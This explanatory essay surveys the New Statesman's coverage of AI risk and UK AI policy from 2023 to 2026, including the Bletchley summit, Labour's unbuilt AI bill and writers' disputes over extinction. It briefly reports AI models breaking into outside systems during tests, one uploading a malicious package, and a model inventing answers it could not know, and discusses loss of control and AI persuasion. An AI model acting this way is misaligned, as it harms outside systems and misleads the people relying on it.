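# The New Statesman on AI risk, AI policy and UK AI strategy

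## What is the New Statesman, and whose views does it print on AI?

The New Statesman is a left-leaning British weekly of politics, books and culture. Sidney and Beatrice Webb founded it in London in April 1913, with support from George Bernard Shaw and other members of the Fabian Society, a socialist group that favoured gradual reform over revolution. For most of its history the magazine has been close to the Labour Party without belonging to it. Labour politicians have edited it, and in the late 1990s it strongly supported Tony Blair's leadership. At the 2019 general election it declined to endorse Labour for the first time. Jason Cowley, its editor from 2008 to 2024, called it a publication "of the left, for the left" and described its politics as "sceptical".

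Its circulation was 43,230 in 2023, up from 36,591 in 2020 but less than half the peak of 93,000 in the mid-1960s. Its owner, Mike Danson, founded the data companies Datamonitor and GlobalData. He bought half of the magazine from the Labour MP Geoffrey Robinson in 2008 and the other half a year later. He also owns Press Gazette, a trade title for journalists. Cowley stepped down as editor in December 2024, and Tom Gatti was acting editor until Tom McTague took over during 2025. The articles on Rishi Sunak's AI policy therefore appeared under one editor and most of those on Labour's record in government under another, which matters for any claim that the magazine's position has changed.

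### Who writes about AI, and where

Most of the New Statesman's writing on AI is signed, and a signed article represents only its author's views. The subjects vary widely. In 2023 the magazine reviewed *The Handover*, David Runciman's book on states, corporations and AI. It also interviewed the founder of AI For Good and the head of Nato's Cyber Security Centre, and reported on the plans of Labour's shadow digital minister. By 2026 it was printing pieces on patients who consult AI before their GP, pollsters who replace real voters with synthetic ones, and whether a language model can learn literary judgement. One writer wanted norms against torturing AI, on grounds other than harm to the machines.

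Some of this is reportage with a comic edge, such as Ella Dorn's *Hubris and human cloning at London's AI summit* (2026), which describes the salesmen at an industry gathering in Shadwell. The podcasts carry interviews, such as the New Statesman's *No Mr Blair, AI will not save us* (2026), with Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a critical book about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It is safer to treat that title as a label for the interview than as the magazine's verdict, because editors at British magazines usually write the headline and the standfirst (the summary line beneath it), often without the contributor's involvement.

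Two newsletters also cover AI when it is in the news. Morning Call is a guide to the day's politics. The Saturday Read recommends the week's essays and reporting, and staff sometimes use it to introduce their own work.

Investigations are rarer and take much longer. In April 2026 the New Statesman (2026) published a long inquiry into the British state's use of AI. It opens with an unnamed person, once involved at the highest level in the government's use of AI, who described a power struggle among the engineers who build the models, the plutocrats who own them and the politicians who want to control them. Will Dunn, the magazine's business editor, wrote in *AI's silent coup*, an edition of the Saturday newsletter, that the inquiry drew on dozens of interviews over a year with current and former ministers, officials, advisers, technologists and MPs. Dunn concluded that the government was "wholly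 unprepared" for the technology and that some officials' belief in AI "borders on religious faith". These are a named reporter's findings, and they rest partly on anonymous sources. An earlier investigation examined the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and advisory body, which promotes government use of AI.

Spotlight, the magazine's policy section, needs to be read with more care because it mixes ordinary journalism with articles by people advocating a policy. It publishes online and in printed supplements, including one in June 2025 on whether Britain needed an AI law. Among the journalism, Tom Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information disclosures to show that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned. Among the advocates, Victoria Collins (2025), a Liberal Democrat MP, wrote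 that Labour's AI plan was an important first step but fell short of making Britain a leader in trustworthy technology. Michael Birtwistle, in *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation*, compared AI without regulation to new cars without road safety laws, an argument that comes from his work on AI law at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Printing such articles shows that the editors think the arguments are worth hearing, but not necessarily that they agree with them.

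The New Statesman also publishes partner content, which outside organisations supply or pay for. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page, where Spotlight lists its articles on the subject, includes *Find creative answers to copyright challenges*, an October 2025 article by Jace Johnson labelled "Partner content". According to its standfirst, Britain can lead on AI through policies that "protect and empower the creative industries". The listing gives Johnson's name but no employer or sponsor, so readers browsing the page can tell that an outside organisation was involved but not which one. The label distinguishes the article from others on the page, such as Darling's report and a column by Séamas O'Reilly attacking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2020 the judges of the British Society of Magazine Editors' awards praised the Spotlight supplements as a "great example of monetising a brand without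 losing its integrity". That describes the business model fairly, but the model also makes it risky to quote a Spotlight article as "the New Statesman" without checking who wrote it.

### What the magazine has said in its own name

A leader is an unsigned editorial that states a publication's own position. The New Statesman ran one on AI, *Britain's AI delusion*, in its issue of 19 March 2025, apparently while Gatti was acting editor. The leader opens with Harold Wilson, who told Labour's 1963 conference that computers already had powers of memory and judgement "far beyond the capacity of any human being". The editors wrote that politicians had repeated the promise ever since, down to Keir Starmer's description of AI as "the defining opportunity of our generation". The magazine has also published the same text under the headline *Tech's checks and balances*.

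The editors' most detailed complaint was about copyright. AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, pictures, film and music, much of it under copyright. The government was considering a rule that would let them train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The editors thought this wrongly put the burden on copyright owners. They said a film studio or publisher that made money from other people's work would be taken to court, and that the same principle should apply to AI companies.

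The editors also complained about the handling of National Health Service (NHS) medical records, which they called the data that American technology companies prize most. They wrote that Britain was paying for the privilege of giving this resource to Palantir, an American data company. That overstates the contract. In 2023 NHS England hired a group led by Palantir to supply software that connects hospital data, and it says the NHS keeps control of the records. The editors' broader worry about relying on a foreign supplier does not depend on the claim that Britain has given the data away.

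The editors' argument about timing is stronger. Facebook reached Britain in 2005 and the iPhone in 2007, yet the main duties under Britain's online safety law were only taking effect in the week the leader was published. The editors feared that if ministers waited as long with AI, the creative industries and the free press would decline as local newspapers and high streets had. They also asked why two decades of digital technology had brought so little growth in wages or productivity. That is a reasonable question for a minister who promises an AI boom, but the slow growth is poor evidence about AI itself. Britain's productivity problem dates from the financial crisis of 2008, long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

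In the leader, the New Statesman's editors wanted copyright enforced against AI developers, NHS data protected and digital platforms held to the responsibilities of publishers, but they proposed no statute or regulator. They accepted that the government was "right to explore the opportunities" of AI. They ended by worrying that ministers would replace British interests with those of a foreign power "no longer unequivocally our ally", meaning the United States under Donald Trump.

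An older editorial, *Bringing Big Tech down to Earth*, apparently from the autumn of 2021, argued that technology magnates who wanted to change the world should start by contributing to the public realm. Together, the two editorials suggest that the magazine distrusts large technology companies and the politicians who defer to them.

They support very little beyond that. The 2025 leader doesn't mention existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The editors also didn't discuss the safety testing of AI models or Labour's promised law on them. A standfirst from 2026 comes closer. It read "we need international cooperation on this volatile technology" after OpenAI's software attacked other platforms. But a standfirst can use "we" to introduce a signed column as easily as a leader, so this one is weak evidence of an editorial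 position. On whether AI might end humanity, the evidence is therefore almost entirely the opinions of individual contributors.

### UK AI policy from 2023 to December 2026

Those contributors were writing about a policy that changed several times. In the spring of 2023 Sunak's Conservative government described its approach to AI regulation as "pro-innovation", which meant relying on existing regulators and passing no new AI law. In May a comment writer in the New Statesman (2023) predicted that the government would "play no effective role" in regulating AI.

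Sunak's tone was already shifting. The New Statesman (2023) reported in June that the prime minister had met Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at Downing Street on 24 May. Both run companies whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The government also committed £100m to a taskforce on AI safety.

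In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak said he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and expected AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet. He also warned that, in an extreme and unlikely case, people could lose control of AI altogether. He announced an AI Safety Institute to study such dangers and argued against rushing to regulate.

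The AI Safety Summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its main product was the Bletchley Declaration. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the summit, described the declaration as a policy paper signed by 28 countries. The signatories affirmed that developers should design and use AI in a way that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The Independent (2023) called it a breakthrough in international diplomacy, but the declaration only stated shared concerns and did not bind anyone to a particular rule.

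The government set up the AI Safety Institute in the same month, building on the taskforce. Its staff test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The institute has never had the legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a closer focus on crime and national security.

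Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. This promised law is the AI bill. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's programme for Parliament, referred to such legislation, but the government's list of planned bills did not include an AI bill.

Ministers first published a plan for growth, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025. It covered investment, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, wrote it. Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, welcomed the plan the next day. Its paper *AI can transform the UK* noted that the prime minister had signed up to all fifty recommendations and urged the government to carry them out quickly or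 "risk being left behind".

Others on the left were less pleased. In *Code Dependency*, published in the journal Renewal, Shearer and Davies (2025) called Labour's language on AI "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential". They argued that the government's approach risked strengthening the technology monopolies, and they wanted wider access to AI, independent research and forms of ownership that serve the public. Their position is close to that of the New Statesman's leader from two months earlier, but they made more policy proposals.

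By the end of 2025, some of the debate within Labour had moved on to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on LabourList, a news site for party supporters, begins with the government's hopes for growth and better services. It argues that those hopes depend on AI that people can use as a tool, while the leading companies are rushing to build autonomous systems that can outcompete people at most valuable mental work. Someone who accepts this argument could support both the Action Plan and a law on superintelligence.

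Starmer did not pass one. By the end of July 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced him as prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan was attending cabinet as AI minister. In a column for the online magazine Hyphen, *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities*, Taj Ali (2026) urged Burnham to take up the subject.

Burnham did so on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he urged countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI, and warned that systems able to improve themselves without human direction might not be far off. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight and independent checks on AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and the use of AI for good ends.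 Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

Nearly two and a half years after Labour took office promising binding rules on AI, the government has not brought an AI bill before Parliament. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. In December, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

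## Do its writers believe that AI could end humanity?

The magazine's main writers on the subject disagree. The philosopher John Gray thinks AI could end what he calls the human era, though probably without killing everyone. Will Dunn has asked whether AI makers who warn of catastrophe mean what they say. The columnist Séamas O'Reilly thinks the AI makers' products are too feeble to cause a catastrophe.

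The scientists the magazine interviewed in 2023 were just as divided. Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, reported on a lecture in Cambridge by Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian AI pioneer who had resigned from Google that March. "I decided to shout fire," Hinton told the audience, adding that he didn't know which way to run. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. According to the New Statesman (2023), Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work and had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of models more powerful than GPT-4. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the fears entirely unfounded. All three were leading experts, so a reader could not settle the question by deferring to expertise.

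### John Gray and the end of the human era

*The human era is ending* (Gray, August 2023) reviews a new edition of James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. It begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought human survival depended on starting it early. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and wrote that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his earlier statement because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

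Gray sides with Good's later view. He argues that a machine that can improve itself can also amend its own programming, and would sooner or later weaken or outwit the rules meant to keep it friendly. It would not have to hate people to be dangerous, because it could destroy them inadvertently and not care.

Gray argues this part of the case least. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) breaks the classic argument into three steps, which are intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, meaning AI whose goals lead it to kill people. Any of these steps could fail. Machines might get better at designing machines and still run short of chips, electricity or experimental data. A very capable system might keep the goals its designers intended. Gray relies here on Barrat and on the observation that ChatGPT's designers don't understand how its abilities developed. That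 is a good reason to distrust anyone who guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that control will fail.

Gray is more interested in the politics. He writes that there is "no chance of any pause", because companies compete for customers and states compete for military advantage. His view rests on a claim he has made in other forms for decades, that humanity cannot act as a single agent. He sees only "shifting multitudes of human beings" with conflicting values and purposes. On this view, people who say that "we" must decide what AI is for are appealing to a collective that doesn't exist.

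For the same reason, Gray expects many machine minds. He calls the idea that evolution tends towards one godlike intelligence a "relic of monotheism" and suggests that Homer's warring gods are a better guide. Rival systems might wreck one another. If they set off a nuclear war, they would destroy much of the infrastructure they run on, and some humans might survive in what remained.

Gray's final worry is what sort of life people would have left. People in the West learn to believe that consciousness makes them uniquely valuable, but he sees no reason why a machine couldn't have it, since minds emerged from matter in cats and gorillas too. Meanwhile, people are swapping difficult relationships for digital companions and daily encounters for video surveillance. He writes that "a depleted human species may linger on" in a world emptied of meaning.

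### What changed by 2026

Gray returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis. He kept most of the argument, including the warring gods and a favourite line from the historian George Dyson about nature being on the side of the machines. But he now treated unemployment, which had been mostly a forecast in 2023, as a more immediate threat. He warned would-be translators, copywriters, lecturers, solicitors and accountants to think again, comparing them to farm labourers after the arrival of the tractor. He expected mass poverty and a harder kind of revolutionary politics. He also wrote that chatbots were taking the place of friends, partners and therapists.

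Gray also had a good new argument. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had presented AGI in their early business plan as the solution to problems too complex for human brains. Gray replied that people disagree about what the problems are. A rising divorce rate might be a symptom of family breakdown or a sign that women have more freedom. Legal assisted dying might reduce suffering or devalue some people's lives. More intelligence won't settle such disputes, because they aren't technical. This counts against anyone who expects AI to replace politics, but it has no bearing on whether AI will kill people.

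In 2023 Gray quoted Hinton's remark that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and in 2026 he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent likelihood that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. The estimate is Hinton's personal judgement, with no working that anyone can check. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gives the same range for killer robots murdering everyone, though both figures are guesses. It also quotes a gloomier remark by Hinton, "My intuition is, we're toast."

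Gray says surprisingly little about Hinton's estimate of a one in ten chance that everyone dies. Later in the essay he writes that AGI will be a shock, but "not because it threatens our extinction as a species". He should either treat that risk as more important than the fate of copywriters or explain why he doesn't believe Hinton.

The other novelty is that Gray treats Hassabis as a hero. He writes that Hassabis "rightly" declined to sign the pause letter of March 2023, and that there is more dignity in playing than in "vainly trying to exit the game". Gray doesn't mention that in May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He does mention that Hassabis has proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps to AGI. Hassabis seems to have rejected a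 particular pause without sharing Gray's view that no pause is possible.

### Does control need a single global agent?

States have limited dangerous technologies before without anything like a collective humanity. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 and the inspections, alliances and export controls around it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that did not join. By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. These governments disagreed about much else, but overlapping interests and some way of checking on one another were enough for them to cooperate without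 shared values.

Gray answers that a few defectors are enough to defeat a ban. "Global bans are unenforceable," he writes, and if America or Europe prohibits some line of research, China and others will carry on. There is some historical support for his view. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

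How much this matters depends on the damage one cheat can do. When factories began making a banned ozone-destroying gas again in the 2010s, scientists noticed it in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating. Gray's pessimism is most persuasive on superintelligence, because a single developer that built an uncontrollable one might do all the harm at once, even if an agreement had restrained every other developer.

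Gray's argument is weaker on detection. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres and advanced chips that very few companies can make, so a large secret project would be hard to supply and hide. Secret projects will become easier as chips and training methods improve, but an agreement that only delayed the most dangerous systems would still give researchers more time to learn how to control them. Gray treats that delay as worthless. Almost all the frontier developers are also American or Chinese, so an effective deal might at first need only those two governments to agree.

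Rivalry between powerful AIs doesn't make people safe either. A contributor to *Imagining the Digital Future* (2026), a collection of expert essays from a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, described a future in which some companies and governments keep control of their own AI but cannot protect their people from everyone else's. In this scenario, uncontrolled systems cause pollution and war on an unprecedented scale, and humanity could die out without any single machine having taken charge. Gray imagines a milder outcome from the same rivalry, largely because he assumes that a nuclear war would hurt machines more than people. The contributor also drew the opposite political conclusion to Gray's, that survival probably depends on international limits on AI that can outthink people.

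### Are the companies' warnings sincere?

Gray may be too quick to accept the danger, but Dunn started with the people advertising it. *Trapped in the AI echo chamber* (Dunn, 2023) reviewed Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* in October, a month before Sunak's public conversation with Musk at the end of the Bletchley summit. Suleyman fears that terrorists and cults will soon have access to powers that once required a rich state. He worries about AI combined with synthetic biology, where the cost of gene sequencing has fallen a millionfold in twenty years and a small DNA synthesiser costs $25,000. He thinks nobody can stop these technologies, but that governments and businesses could contain them with the kind of safety culture that made flying safer than walking beside a road.

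Dunn found both dangers convincing but doubted the people warning about them, and he used a children's book to explain why. In Julia Donaldson's *The Highway Rat*, a duck lures a greedy rat into a cave where the rat's own echo seems to promise him cake. Dunn compared language models to the echo, because they calculate the output a listener is most likely to accept. He asked whether AI executives believe the echo, like the rat, or know what it is and profit from it, like the duck. The day after OpenAI announced a voice feature for ChatGPT, one of the company's executives wrote that a spoken conversation with it had made her feel "heard & warm".

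He gives two commercial reasons for a company to talk up catastrophe. Power attracts investors even when it is destructive, and a company that seems to hold the only solution can help write its own regulations. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that OpenAI's products could do "significant harm to the world" unless governments worked with the industry. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, gained $34bn in market value that day. But Microsoft was worth more than $2 trillion, and a rise of about 1.5 per cent in a day is ordinary for a share price.

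The suspicion about motive is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. A drug company gains when people take a disease seriously, and the disease may be serious anyway. The motive does affect how much weight a listener should give the company's word. Dunn more or less accepts this. He advised politicians to listen to people like Suleyman and also ask, "is this guy for real?"

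Some of the people who gave warnings had less to gain and were not obviously selling anything. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google, and Bengio was a university professor. In September 2026 a researcher called Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, with a warning that The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported. Dunn's later reporting also complicates the theory. A former official told him that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had objected to Sunak's focus on safety with the words "You're putting people off AI". If talk of doom were simply good marketing, Meta would have had less reason to complain.

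The science writer Philip Ball makes a version of the argument that the resignations don't refute. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) contends that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. A researcher who leaves a company can still hold its beliefs. Ball's article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed. Ball's argument could explain why sincere people are mistaken, but it would apply equally to reassuring insiders such as LeCun, and it doesn't answer the arguments about machines.

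The New Statesman has remained suspicious of the motives behind warnings about AI. A standfirst on its topic page, apparently from April 2026, reads "Apocalyptic warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model boost its proprietor's image". The warnings may well have done so, but Anthropic's models were also dangerous. In September the company disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and that a later Mythos model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

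### Is the technology any good?

O'Reilly (2026), in *AI will not save us*, a column of 23 February, calls AI a "bubble perched upon a pyramid". He puts the industry's spending at $700bn and its revenue at less than $60bn a year. He thinks AI will probably never be clever enough to replace human labour in any meaningful way, let alone art, science or human connection, but he fears that employers will believe the hype and sack tens of millions of people anyway. He would dislike AI even without the bubble, citing scams, sexual images made without consent, chatbots that feed delusions, and algorithms that choose military targets.

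Two months later, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, O'Reilly (2026) complained in *Sam Altman isn't another bullshit artist* that journalists report whatever technology bosses predict as if it were news. He does not believe that ChatGPT will "save, rule, or destroy, the planet any time soon". He writes that OpenAI is very far from making a useful search engine or calculator, let alone a superintelligence, and that its product can't reliably count the Rs in "strawberry".

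The claim about science was outdated before the year ended. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, and a computer had checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem with AI himself, disputes the credit. The same month, according to an AFP report, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

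His complaint about errors has held up better. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guessed at 59 per cent of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of admitting it didn't know. A system can evidently help solve a great mathematical problem and still invent facts. The bubble may also be real even if the technology proves useful, just as investors in Victorian railways lost fortunes on lines that carried passengers for a century.

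O'Reilly thinks AI won't destroy the planet because it barely works. The autumn's results weaken that argument. Anyone who still agrees with his conclusion needs a different premise, perhaps that people will keep capable systems under control or refuse to give them dangerous powers.

A colleague, Hayward (2026), had already objected to the strawberry jokes in April, in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*. He wrote that cultural leftists had "largely sneered" at AI because of such mistakes, and suspected that they were really afraid for their jobs. His guess about their motive proves no more than Dunn's did. His larger point was that AI had already changed how America fights wars and that voters were angry. He allowed that the sceptics might be right about the technology, but thought the political upheaval would come either way, led by graduates who had to compete with machines.

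### Who controls the politics of AI models?

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a long investigation from April 2026, is about power, and whether AI's makers are "helping themselves" to Britain. Dunn tells readers that it is not about whether AI will become sentient or take their jobs. Officials told him that text from a language model had already gone into an act of Parliament. The Treasury used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review. The models behind these tools come almost entirely from America and China. Tom McTague, the editor, discussed the findings with Dunn on a New Statesman podcast, *AI is embedded in the British state*.

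The best evidence comes from the written instructions of owners and governments. Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, to avoid "woke" answers in a system prompt, the hidden set of directions that developers give a model. Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Dunn found British high-street banks using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Outsiders can also interfere by filling the internet with text that developers will later feed to their models. In October 2025 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots hundreds of questions about the war in Ukraine. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources attributed to Russian intelligence.

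Some of Dunn's other examples are weaker. On 3 January ChatGPT denied that American forces had entered Venezuela, but a model that hasn't looked up the day's news has no information about events after its training data end, so the error is evidence of unreliability rather than of anyone's politics. Dunn also found that Google offered an AI summary for "Biden dementia" but not for "Trump dementia", though he conceded that such results vary. He establishes that foreign companies could tilt the advice British ministers read, but he doesn't identify a decision that they changed.

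The investigation does bear on extinction in one place, where it discusses persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg, who led a study of chatbot conversations with nearly 80,000 British people, told Dunn that the models were very persuasive and becoming more so. Hinton had warned mainly about persuasion when he met Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Officials were imagining chatbots that ran amok and launched nuclear weapons. According to someone at the meeting, Hinton pointed out that Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

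### The argument in late 2026

Hinton's point answers one of the most common objections to talk of extinction. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, a sceptical column about Coxon's resignation, Lowry (2026) argues that people who have seen the *Terminator* films are unlikely to give AI custody of nuclear weapons. But a sufficiently persuasive system would only need to influence someone who had custody. Lowry's complaint that ChatGPT makes mistakes is stronger, though unreliable software can be dangerous too. He also quotes a current Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

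Outside the magazine, another contributor to Imagining the Digital Future thought extinction could be more likely than not and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The contributor said extinction might come suddenly, through a rogue system, or gradually, as people lost their influence over the world. In the left-wing American magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that a spate of alarming reports justified fear and aggressive regulation. An essay in The Spectator Australia, sister title to the New Statesman's conservative rival, urged the British government to act before superintelligence arrived, possibly within two to five years. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) takes the other side in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He separates AI safety from AI doom, so someone can want careful engineering without expecting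 the apocalypse.

The break-ins of 2026 strengthen the case for worrying about control, because models did real damage that nobody had asked for. They are far from evidence that a system could resist every attempt to shut it down, or could kill eight billion people. That argument still depends on forecasts of much more capable machines. Garton Ash found experts in Silicon Valley who expected AI to be training its own successors within a couple of years, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

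Some of the New Statesman's plainest statements of the danger have come from its readers. One commented below O'Reilly's February column that a superintelligence could kill everyone because people occupy space it could use for something else. Another, commenting below "The silent coup", shared Gray's view of the race but thought the American and Chinese governments could end it. This reader argued that a British pause would achieve nothing while American companies raced on, and that the US and China should lead a global agreement to treat AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning.

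## How did it cover the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute and Labour's first proposals?

The New Statesman gave Rishi Sunak's government some credit for bringing American and Chinese officials together at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. But its writers that month were more interested in jobs, public services and binding rules for AI companies. Most of the coverage is in three articles, two published during the summit and one in a supplement on Labour policy three weeks later.

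### A think tank's alternative agenda

On 1 November, the day the summit opened, *The Research Brief*, a weekly column in the New Statesman's Spotlight section, summarised a paper by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank. Spotlight wrote the column as a chat between a curious reader and someone who had read the paper. "You mean no existential panic?" the reader asks. "How do I sign up?" The tone was approving, but the column reports other people's ideas, so the proposals were IPPR's, not the magazine's.

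Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) made three proposals in *Artificial intelligence for public value creation*. The first was an industrial strategy that would use subsidies, taxes and public digital infrastructure to steer companies towards useful products, such as software that does nurses' record-keeping so they have more time for patients. The second was a new body, the Advanced AI Monitoring Hub, to supervise the most important AI systems. The third was that competition regulators should act early, before a few firms dominated the market. Microsoft had supplied $13bn of the roughly $14bn that OpenAI had raised by then.

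The hub was the most original idea. Financial supervisors in Britain can examine detailed data on the mortgages that banks hold, and IPPR wanted something similar for AI. Staff at the hub would query companies' usage data directly to see what people used a system for, instead of relying on the developer's summary. The hub would cover any system that was very large or capable, had many users, helped to make significant decisions or had learned from sensitive data such as medical records. In a press release, *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023), IPPR said the hub should be more ambitious and better resourced than Sunak's planned AI Safety Institute.

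Spotlight also reported that the paper proposed outright bans on using AI for facial recognition, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) and manipulation. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had taken these examples from the European Union's draft AI Act. Their position on facial recognition was less absolute than the column suggests, since they would have let developers train it on images of the whole population "for approved cases". Britain has adopted facial recognition rather than banning it. The New Statesman's AI page lists a May 2026 article by Rhi Storer whose standfirst describes the country deploying the technology "at scale" while the law catches up.

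Spotlight's column misleadingly presented the paper as a call to look beyond "harms and AI safety", which sounds as if IPPR thought ministers were worrying too much. IPPR did want more attention to the benefits, but it also thought the government's idea of safety was too narrow. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan divided the risks into misuse, such as making pathogens; accidents, including powerful systems that people cannot control; and structural harms, such as mass unemployment or monopoly. They complained that the summit concentrated on misuse. That was a little unfair to Sunak, who warned about losing control of AI in his speech the day after the press release.

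### Hayward on Sunak and the voters

Freddie Hayward had followed Sunak's policy since the spring. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) opens with "We could all die", a reference to that week's statement on extinction by scientists and industry leaders. Hayward worried that existing regulators would lack the power to curb AI's dangers, and that Britain would be squeezed between American and European rules.

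Hayward was kinder about the diplomacy in November. In *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, published on the summit's second day, he quoted a Downing Street insider who was proud of "getting the US, EU and China in a room together", and called the gathering a testament to British diplomacy. He also dismissed the idea that America had snubbed Britain by announcing its own safety institute, arguing that the summit was meant to draw attention to AI. His reservation was that Britain might become the next Geneva or Reykjavik, "a place where bigger nations come to carve up the world".

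Hayward mainly criticised Sunak's decision to wait and see how the technology developed, which reminded him of the failure to regulate social media in the 2010s and reckless banking in the 2000s. Social media is the closer comparison, because Britain had no dedicated law on online harms until 2023, when the platforms were already part of daily life. British banks did have a regulator and detailed rules before the crash, but supervisors failed to use their powers well. The banking example therefore supports IPPR's case for capable supervisors at least as much as it supports a new law. Sunak had argued in his speech the week before that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it doesn't yet understand. This was a fair reason to delay detailed technical standards, but a weaker reason not to make companies tell the government what they were building.

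Labour proposed such a requirement that morning, saying companies should have to report to a regulatory body before training models above a certain level of capability. Hayward thought Labour's approach, "or at least rhetoric", was closer to the public mood. He cited a Survation poll for Luminate, a foundation that funds work on the power of technology companies, in which 71 per cent of people thought technology companies should "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer" and 12 per cent preferred "rapid innovation, even if it involves taking risks".

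The gap is too wide to be sampling error in a properly conducted poll, so it is good evidence that people would rather companies were careful. But the question was about how companies should behave, and neither option mentioned a law or a regulator. Someone could choose safety and still trust the companies to provide it voluntarily, as Sunak largely did. The only drawback of caution that the question mentioned was that it would take more time. People might have answered differently if the drawback had been a delayed cancer drug or a job that went to another country. Hayward didn't give the poll's sample size or dates.

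Other polls support him better. In a YouGov survey of 18 and 19 October, reported in Control AI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 78 per cent supported a global watchdog for AI and 8 per cent opposed one. Control AI, which paid for the survey, campaigns for strict limits on the technology, but at least these questions were about regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of earlier research, also found that people generally believed regulation was needed. They liked AI in health research but worried about its use in deciding who gets welfare benefits.

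None of this shows that AI would change many votes. Hayward accepted that the cost of living would matter far more than AI to people who could no longer afford a holiday.

### What would Labour do instead?

In *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* (24 November), Sarah Dawood described Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk as the summit's "resounding image" and noted that Keir Starmer had accused Sunak of "fanboying". She then set out the plans of Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow science secretary.

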